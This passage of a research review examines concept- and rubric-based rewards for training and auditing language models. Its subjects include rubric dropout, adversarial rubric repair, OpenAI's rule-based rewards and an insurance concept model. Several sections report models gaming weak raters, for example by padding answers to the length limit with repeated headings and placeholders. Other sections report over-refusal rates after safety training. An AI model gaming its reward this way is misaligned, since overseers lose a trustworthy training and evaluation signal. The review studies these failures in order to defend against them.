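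Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 10 points because it is one point better on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, both answers keep a lead of 5 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 10 or 0, while the second's usually stays between 3 and 7. The signal for broad improvement is therefore steadier than the signal for exploiting one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

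They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the rater. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the trained models' answers to questions from separate benchmarks. The table shows Sonnet's average scores from late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Overseen model | Medicine, full rubric | 30% removed | 50% removed | Science, full rubric | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
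| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the score in these tests, and it requires no extra compute. On the science questions, the largest gains were on criteria that required analysis, such as comparing findings or stating limitations, and gains were smaller on criteria that required an example. Every late answer to these questions from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on full rubrics reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

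Dropout, which removed half the criteria, slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The largest model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, since the full-rubric peak was 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. A developer would need an independent signal to find the peak, such as occasional scores from the stronger model, which costs about 20 times as much per token.

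A developer can remove too much of the rubric. With 60% removed, the medical score was half a point lower than with the full rubric. Near-duplicate criteria are also a problem, because if each of two has a 50% chance of being removed independently, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to half, and it improved the results further at every model size.

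An existing method takes the opposite approach, and it did worse than no remedy. It gives extra weight to the criteria on which the model's answers differ most, since those seem to carry the most information. Its late score in medicine was 27.0, against 28.2 for the full rubric, and the weak rater overcredited more criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues suspect that the method puts pressure on exactly the criteria that the model is learning to game. Each condition had only one run, so small differences like this one could be chance. Nobody has yet tested dropout with a strong rater, which would leave less gaming to prevent.

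Dropout helps auditors because it leaves the published rule unchanged. Developers still use the full rubric to define what they want and to score the finished model. Only the reward at each training step is based on a random sample of the rubric.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find them before training begins. One model writes a bad answer that should still get full marks under the rubric. A rater checks that it gets full marks, and a separate judge checks that the flaw is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the sound criteria are still there. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

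In the simplest example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric adds a check for that error.

On pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing an actual bad answer. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria, not longer lists.

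Three small models trained on repaired rubrics got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some margins were narrow. The experiment did not measure gaming directly, but repaired rubrics led on every measure that corrected for length or style, which suggests that the models were not winning by padding their answers. The researchers call this evidence indirect.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of generated rubrics. Each task pressures the model to reach a conclusion that the supplied evidence doesn't support, so an honest model has to say that the evidence doesn't support it. In one task, the model is told to give a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. A generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of evidence were evidence of no effect. An answer written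 to exploit the rubric scored 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

The test counts a rubric as exploited when a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. On 150 tasks, 8% to 26% of rubrics were exploited, depending on which of 11 models wrote them. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed a prepared list of what the evidence did and did not support were never exploited on the same 45 tasks. Good rubrics are therefore possible for these tasks, but writing them took knowledge that the 11 models did not have.

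Asking for better rubrics helped only somewhat. With an added instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, the share of hard tasks that were exploited fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was large enough to be unlikely by chance, before correcting for the three comparisons.

These percentages depend heavily on the model that decides which answers are dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept the rubrics, answers and scores fixed, the exploited share was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6-sol and 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash. The results also varied between rubrics for the same task. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and for 27 of those tasks some rubrics were exploited and others were not. A developer could therefore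 generate several rubrics and attack each before choosing one.

The attacking model in this test could read the rubric, which a model in training usually can't. The results therefore show that a loophole exists, but they don't show that training would find it. In the two CHERRL runs without gaming, the loophole went unused for hundreds of steps.

### Why selection and training give different results

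Best-of-n selection puts much less pressure on a reward model than training does, because it can make any particular answer at most n times as likely. If a model writes a certain kind of misleading answer once in 10,000 attempts, such answers can make up at most 0.16% of the best-of-16 picks, or 2.6% with n = 256. Training has no such limit, because rewarding an answer in one round makes it more likely in the next. In CHERRL, patterns that were rare at first came to dominate the top-scoring answers.

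The early results of the training studies also look favorable. In the dropout experiments, the weak rater's and the stronger model's scores rose together in medicine until about step 240. A developer who trained for 200 steps and then checked the result would have correctly reported a success.

The studies also differ in what they compared. Go and colleagues found that named features resisted gaming better than a conventional reward model did. The 2026 studies found that models game named criteria, but none trained a second model on a holistic judge for the same number of steps. With long training, models may learn to game both and game the holistic judge sooner. The benefit of naming concepts would then be to delay gaming and to record which criteria failed.

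A stronger rater helped in both settings. Replacing Flan-T5 with GPT-3.5 improved selection, and replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B stopped the exploitation rate from rising. However, the models overseen in the training runs were small, with at most 32 billion parameters. A developer training a leading model would have trouble finding a rater that much stronger than the model it scores.

The type of criterion probably matters too, though no study has varied it while holding everything else fixed. The 2023 experiment used the same 13 features for every prompt, so in long training a model could easily learn a template that scores well on them. But five of those features measured faults, including repetition and excessive length. The medical rubrics of 2026 were far more specific, but they gave almost no weight to the faults that the models trained on them later developed.

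## Studies in working settings: chatbot safety training and insurance claims

OpenAI has used concept scores to train commercial chatbots, and researchers have tried a concept-based model on a global insurer's accident claims. Both cases are closer to everyday use than the experiments described so far. In other studies, researchers have observed people reading and correcting concept scores, which matters because a readable rule helps only if someone uses it well.

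### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI reports in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since it launched GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. Mu and colleagues, who developed it, wanted to rely less on human comparisons of answers, because annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. In one experiment, when comparing answers to self-harm prompts, some annotators favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

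The method starts from a written policy with three types of response. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for someone who may harm themselves, also acknowledges the person's feelings. For everything else, the model should comply. The rater answers yes-or-no questions about each response, drawn from a list of 21 concepts that OpenAI calls propositions, such as "refuses", "judgmental" and "contains disallowed content".

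Ranking rules then order the combinations from better to worse. If a request calls for a hard refusal, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above a response with the harmful content. If the request is harmless, any refusal ranks low. In training, an automatic labeler chose one of three rules for each prompt, depending on whether it called for compliance, a hard refusal or a soft refusal. People agreed with the labeler on 85% of the prompts it marked "comply", 90% of those it marked for hard refusal and 96% of those it marked for soft refusal. If the labeler picks the wrong rule, a good answer can be ranked low even when the rule is easy to read.

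The reward is

total reward = helpfulness model's score + w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ

The helpfulness model is an ordinary opaque reward model, trained on people's judgments of which answers are more helpful. Most of the s values are the rater's probabilities for single concepts. The other five are scores for whole classes of response, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The system calculates these by multiplying concept probabilities and rescaling the results. If the rater gives 0.9 to "apology", 0.9 to "refuses" and 0.1 to "judgmental", a simple version of the "ideal" score before rescaling would be 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.73. "Judgmental" therefore affects the reward both through its own weight and through the class scores, so its weight alone understates its influence.

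To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write one ideal response and three responses with known flaws for each of about 6,700 prompts. The fitting program looks for weights that make each better response outscore each worse one by at least 1 point. It fits only 18 to 23 weights for each type of response, so it runs in a couple of minutes on a laptop.

### How accurate the rater was

The researchers labeled by hand which concepts were true of each of 518 responses. The rater's average accuracy on these labels rose with model size across the four models tested: 43.78%, 68.05%, 74.84% and 93.63%. The largest model was comparable in size to GPT-4. The team had used the same responses to tune the rater's prompts, so accuracy on new text may be somewhat lower.

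An accuracy of 43.78% is worse than chance on a yes-or-no question. The smallest model was right about "threatening language" only 2.85% of the time, probably because it answered yes to nearly everything. Accuracy on a single concept could also fall as model size increased, which the averages don't show. On "refuses", it was 94% for the second-smallest model, 29% for the next size up and 98% for the largest. A developer who switches to a bigger rater can't assume that every concept score will become more accurate.

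Even the largest rater was right only 83% of the time about whether a response fully complied with the request, compared with over 99% for threats and insults. Full compliance is the hardest of these to judge because the rater has to determine whether the answer is complete and accurate.

### Safety and usefulness after training

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. The first had only helpfulness training. The second also learned from human comparisons of responses to safety prompts, and the third learned from the rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. The combined score is 2su/(s + u), where s is the share of responses without unsafe content and u is the share of harmless requests that the model didn't refuse.

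| Training | Without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined, human judges | Combined, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| Human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 | 94.4 |

The lead over human safety data is clear, but the 1.3-point lead over helpfulness training is not much bigger than its margin of error. Taken at face value, the table also suggests that a chatbot hardly needs safety training, since the model that had none scored 95.8.

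That impression comes from the mix of prompts. The human judges classed 283 prompts as harmless and only 70 as calling for a hard refusal, and the first column covers all the prompts. If the helpfulness-only model's unsafe responses, 6% of its total, all came from those 70 prompts, it gave unsafe content on roughly 30% of them. A separate test on 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot users is consistent with this estimate. Three automated checks put the rate of unsafe content at 14% to 31% for the helpfulness-only model, 4% to 5% for the model with rule-based rewards, and about 1% or less for the model with human safety data.

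The rules therefore prevented most of the unsafe responses while keeping the model almost as willing to answer harmless questions. Human data prevented more unsafe responses but led the model to refuse 15% of harmless requests. A developer who considers one unsafe answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human data, regardless of the combined score.

The human data also had a flaw that may not be typical. The first model trained on it refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts had come with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model learned to score refusing nearly as high as answering. The team added examples of bad refusals by hand and trained again. This is a good argument for explicit rules, since someone writing them is unlikely to forget a penalty for refusing harmless requests. But the 91.7 comes from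 a model trained on one repaired dataset, and a model trained on better data might have scored higher.

The automated scores have a different weakness. The same concepts and the same kind of rater produced both the training reward and the test result, so the human judgments matter here. Each safety prompt appeared only once in training, so the study can't show whether the model would have learned to game the concepts over a longer run, as models did in the 2026 experiments.

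### What the opaque reward leaves unexplained

An auditor who knows every concept score and weight still can't calculate the total reward in this system, or rank two responses with certainty, because the helpfulness model adds a number that nobody can break down. If the readable part scores a polite refusal 2 points higher than a judgmental one, but the helpfulness model scores the judgmental one 3 points higher, the judgmental refusal gets the higher total reward.

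The fitted weights are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a judgmental refusal 3.0 and a polite one 2.2. For the polite one to win by 1 point, the readable part has to penalize "judgmental" by about 1.8. If the helpfulness model scored both equally, a penalty of about 1 would be enough. The weight therefore reflects both how much the policy's writers dislike judgmental language and how much the helpfulness model's scores need correcting.

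In one experiment, the balance between the rule and the opaque reward strongly affected the model's behavior. Mu and colleagues replaced the fitted weights for the five classes with hand-set ones: 1 for an ideal response, 1/3 for an acceptable one, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one and −1 for disallowed content. When they trained a medium-sized model with these weights, only 2.9% of its responses to prompts that called for a hard refusal had the ideal style. Multiplying every weight by 10 raised this to 67.5%. The ratios between the weights did not change, so someone who read the rule without knowing the scale of the opaque reward would have expected the same behavior in both cases.

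OpenAI deliberately kept the opaque reward model. It says it makes the rules just strong enough to enforce safety, so that the ordinary reward model can still guide things like writing style. This is sensible for training a product, since nobody has a good list of concepts for fine prose. It is less suitable for an audit, because the readable part of the reward is no larger than safety requires.

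The opaque part may not have been needed on safety prompts, though. When the researchers removed it for those prompts only, the medium-sized model's combined score fell from 94.1 to 92.7, with slightly more needless refusals. A developer willing to accept that loss could use a reward that people can recompute for safety prompts and keep the ordinary reward model for everything else.

### What developers use now

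OpenAI has described a different approach since the 2024 rule-based rewards paper. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI writes that its main reasoning models now learn its safety policies directly and reason about them, a method it calls deliberative alignment. It doesn't mention rule-based rewards there, so it may or may not still train with them.

For moderation, OpenAI uses an internal tool called Safety Reasoner and has released open-weight models that work in a similar way. The model reads a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies to the content, and returns a verdict. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' verdicts. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power. To use less computing power, small classifiers first pick out content on topics such as biology or self-harm,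 and the reasoning model checks only that content.

With this design, people can still change the written policy without training a new classifier, which is one of the main benefits of named concepts. But no published formula connects the policy to the verdict. The same was true of the raters described earlier that read a whole rubric and gave one rating, though here an auditor can also read the model's own account of its reasoning.

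OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. It also tested the released models on several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.2% for GPT-5. The models' accuracy on individual labels is higher than these scores. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a model that got each label right 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time.

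Weighted rubrics are still common in research on training. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, a 2026 method for training research agents, the reward combines a weighted average of rubric scores with smaller rewards for format, citation quality and tool use. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has a model write separate criteria for each prompt and instructs it to make them hard to satisfy through templates, keywords or length. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the rater, because medium-sized models struggle to apply complicated rubrics. The training target for each criterion is the median score from several leading models, so the rater will probably repeat any errors those models share. These papers describe research methods, so they are weaker evidence about how companies train the models they release.

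### Accident claims at an insurance company

Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, studied a decision for which the law restricts the reasons that can be used. An insurer deciding who is liable for a car accident may consider whether a driver ran a red light, but not the driver's nationality. With an ordinary language model, the insurer can't verify which of these the model used.

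Their model classifies a written account of an accident as showing that the insured driver is fully liable, partly liable or not liable. It uses BERT as a trained encoder, so it works differently from a prompted rater. A domain expert defined eight concepts, four for each vehicle: liable, not liable, took defensive action, and took no defensive action. For each concept, the system averages the encodings of sentences that people had labeled as examples, which gives it a typical example to compare against. It then scores every sentence in a new account by

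similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the sentence and the typical example, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a score of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. The highest-scoring sentence sets the concept's score for the whole account, so the system can show an adjuster the sentence behind each score.

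An industry expert decided whether each concept should count for or against each outcome. Training could change the size of a weight but not its sign. The concept "insured vehicle liable" therefore always counts toward a verdict of "liable", and training can't produce a negative weight like the one on "relevance" in the 2023 reward model described earlier.

Four of the eight concepts are judgments about liability. Kenny and Shah chose broad concepts, rather than specific ones such as "ran a red light", so that each concept would apply to more accidents. But to check the score for "insured vehicle liable", an auditor has to settle much of the question the system was supposed to answer.

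People also found the concepts hard to apply. Two labeling vendors marked the passages that showed each concept in 2,000 accounts. They chose the same concept and exactly the same text only 2.65% of the time. Agreement rose to 61.2% when the researchers also counted cases where one vendor's passage contained the other's.

Kenny and Shah treat 61.2% as the most any model could realistically achieve. By that standard, their model did fairly well. It ranked the right concept first for 45.9% of labeled sentences, three quarters of the supposed maximum. The comparison is rough because the vendors had to find relevant passages in a whole account, while the model only had to name the concept in a sentence that somebody had already marked.

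### Where the accuracy went

The paper's headline figure is a 7.34-point drop in classification accuracy, averaged over two datasets. On the insurance claims, accuracy fell by 7.93 points, from 68.68% for the unrestricted model to 60.75%. On a public set of beer reviews, it fell by 6.75 points, from 84.16% to 77.41%.

Kenny and Shah attribute the drop to requiring the model to use permissible, human-defined concepts. Their other results on the insurance claims suggest that most of the drop has a different cause. They also trained versions of the model that invented their own concepts, and versions that read the whole account before scoring each sentence.

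| Version | Accuracy on liability | Right concept ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 68.7% | – |
| Reads whole account, invents concepts | 69.0% | 12.3% |
| Reads whole account, human concepts | 66.3% | 19.8% |
| Reads each sentence alone, invents concepts | 63.3% | 7.3% |
| Reads each sentence alone, human concepts | 60.8% | 45.9% |

Among the versions in the table, using human concepts lowered performance by about 2.5 points when the model read each sentence alone and by 2.7 points when it read the whole account. With two other ways of reading the whole account, the drop was 3.3 and 4.2 points. Reading sentences in isolation lowered performance by more than 5 points, which is unsurprising because a sentence like "he turned left" is little help in judging liability without the rest of the story.

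However, the more accurate version with human concepts is hard to recommend for an audit. It ranked the right concept first for only 19.8% of sentences, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight. The likely cause is leakage from the rest of the account, although the study did not measure it. A prompted rater might avoid some of these errors because it could read the whole account and still answer a specific question about it, but nobody has compared the two methods on these claims.

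### Eight insurance adjusters

Kenny and Shah also tested the system with eight full-time claims adjusters. Each classified eight real accounts, four with the model's help and four without. The help consisted of the model's prediction and the sentence that had contributed most to it. The adjusters were in two groups, which got help on opposite halves of the accounts so that differences in difficulty would cancel out.

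Adjusters took 110 seconds per account on average with help and 123 seconds without it. They rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7 with help and 6.4 without. Kenny and Shah conclude that people benefit from the system even though it is less accurate than an unrestricted model.

The data are too limited to support this. Five adjusters were faster with help and three were slower, and the standard errors of the average times were about 15 and 30 seconds. The study's statistically significant result for time comes from comparing the adjusters who sped up with those who slowed down, and these groups differ in their change in speed by definition.

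The adjusters made only one mistake, so help could hardly have improved their accuracy. In all eight accounts, the insured driver was clearly either fully liable or not liable at all. The study left out cases of shared liability, where an adjuster would presumably have the most use for a second opinion. It also compared the system only with working without AI. An opaque model's prediction might have saved as much time, and Kenny and Shah acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation.

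### What people do when they can correct scores

Papers on concept models often report large gains from "human intervention" without involving any people. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program raised the scores of concepts that the dataset listed as present, and accuracy on a large set of photographs rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program added a concept belonging to the correct answer, which a person could do only if they already knew the answer. This raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes that the model most often got wrong.

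Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied how people correct a model's concept scores. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right about 70% of them. They could use sliders to change the model's scores for 22 clinical concepts. Seven of them made 93 changes in total, only 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis.

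The doctors' corrections generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept scores, but the model's diagnoses did not get better overall. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weights the concepts differently than a doctor would. The doctors themselves were right 78.6% of the time when they had made corrections and 78.0% when they hadn't. The study included so few people that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

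In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Players who saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of their cards, made better moves than players who saw only the suggestion. Letting players correct the concepts did not significantly improve their moves further. Players who made corrections agreed with the model more often, 87% of the time compared with 77%. Among players whose model was initially accurate, those who made corrections did no better than those who didn't, which Furby and colleagues interpret as a sign of over-trust.

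The larger study by Bogani and colleagues, described at the start of this report, gives better evidence on over-reliance because it recorded what people did when the model was wrong. Participants who saw only the model's answer followed its mistakes 45% of the time, compared with 32% for those who could also see the concepts. This is the best evidence in these studies that displaying concepts protects people from a model's errors, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Showing the concepts also takes much less work than building a way to correct them.

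The same study suggests that corrections can introduce more errors than they fix. For emails, participants changed 22% of the concept scores that disagreed with the dataset's labels, but also 9% of those that agreed. If fewer than about 29% of a system's scores are wrong, people who behave this way will spoil more scores than they fix. With 10 wrong scores out of 100, they would fix about 2 and spoil about 8. For sparrows, the figures were 33% and 5%, so the break-even point is about 13%. Some of these changes were probably experiments to see how the answer would change, and the email labels are debatable, so the real damage would be smaller. Still, a system that lets reviewers change verdicts should record each correction and have a second person check a sample.

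Using the concepts may also make people more skeptical. In both of Bogani and colleagues' experiments, participants who had changed at least one concept rated the model lower on outperforming a novice than those who had seen only its answers. Slightly less trust could be an improvement, since people often followed the model's wrong answers.

### When a model names the concepts

A person can correct a concept's score only if they understand its name, and language models now write many of these names. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of 33,732 concepts. They grouped millions of machine-written tags, had a language model name each group, and then tested whether the names made sense to people.

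For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually common in texts about it:

lift = share of the concept's texts that contain the word / share of all texts that contain it

A word that appears in 2% of a concept's texts and 0.1% of all texts has a lift of 20. Nine people looked at lists of such words for 100 concepts and named the concepts without seeing the machine's names. They called 55% of the lists recognizable, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent.

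Eight people then rated how well different names fit the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the human-written names 3.50. Names taken from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less, so the raters were not approving every plausible name.

The machine had an advantage because it had access to the tags when it chose names, while people had only the word lists. The bigger limitation for oversight is that the system can apply a name to the wrong texts even when the name fits its word list perfectly. When the trained annotator assigned concepts to new passages, a language model rated their relevance at only 2.94 out of 5 on average. And if the evidence for a concept is judged incoherent 17% of the time, a fluent name may give an auditor false confidence that she knows what the score measures.

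### Scoring safety without outcome data

None of these studies measured whether concept scoring reduced harm. The OpenAI researchers judged whether responses followed a policy, not what users did with them. The insurance labels record how much liability the insured driver was assigned, so a model that matches them will also reproduce any unfairness in those decisions. The studies of doctors and sparrow watchers had correct answers for comparison, but they were experiments in which no patient's treatment depended on the results.

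The published cases probably also show better results than the average attempt. OpenAI and the makers of the concept library evaluated their own systems, and a company that tried concept scoring and dropped it would have little reason to write a paper. The insurer's data are private, so outsiders cannot rerun that analysis.

Some organizations have to choose a model before any outcome data exist. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, describe a tool for this situation and use it to compare two models for the Norwegian public sector. One language model plays a user in a set of risky scenarios, the candidate model responds, and a rater grades each conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The tool reports

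score = 100 × sum of grades / (4 × number of scenarios)

and, separately, the share of scenarios graded 0. Suppose a model gets 4 in seven scenarios and 0 in the eighth. It scores 87.5, while a model that gets 3 in all eight scores only 75, although the first model failed badly once and the second never did.

Gautam and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, so they checked whether the tool could tell ordinary models from copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. With a capable rater, it nearly always could. With the smallest rater, it missed 44% of the failures that a much stronger model rated as serious, compared with about 10% for the two larger local raters. They state that passing these checks does not prove that a high score means safety in actual use. In the Norwegian comparison, which of the two models scored as safer depended on the type of scenario and on whether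 the agency looked at the average score or the severe failures.
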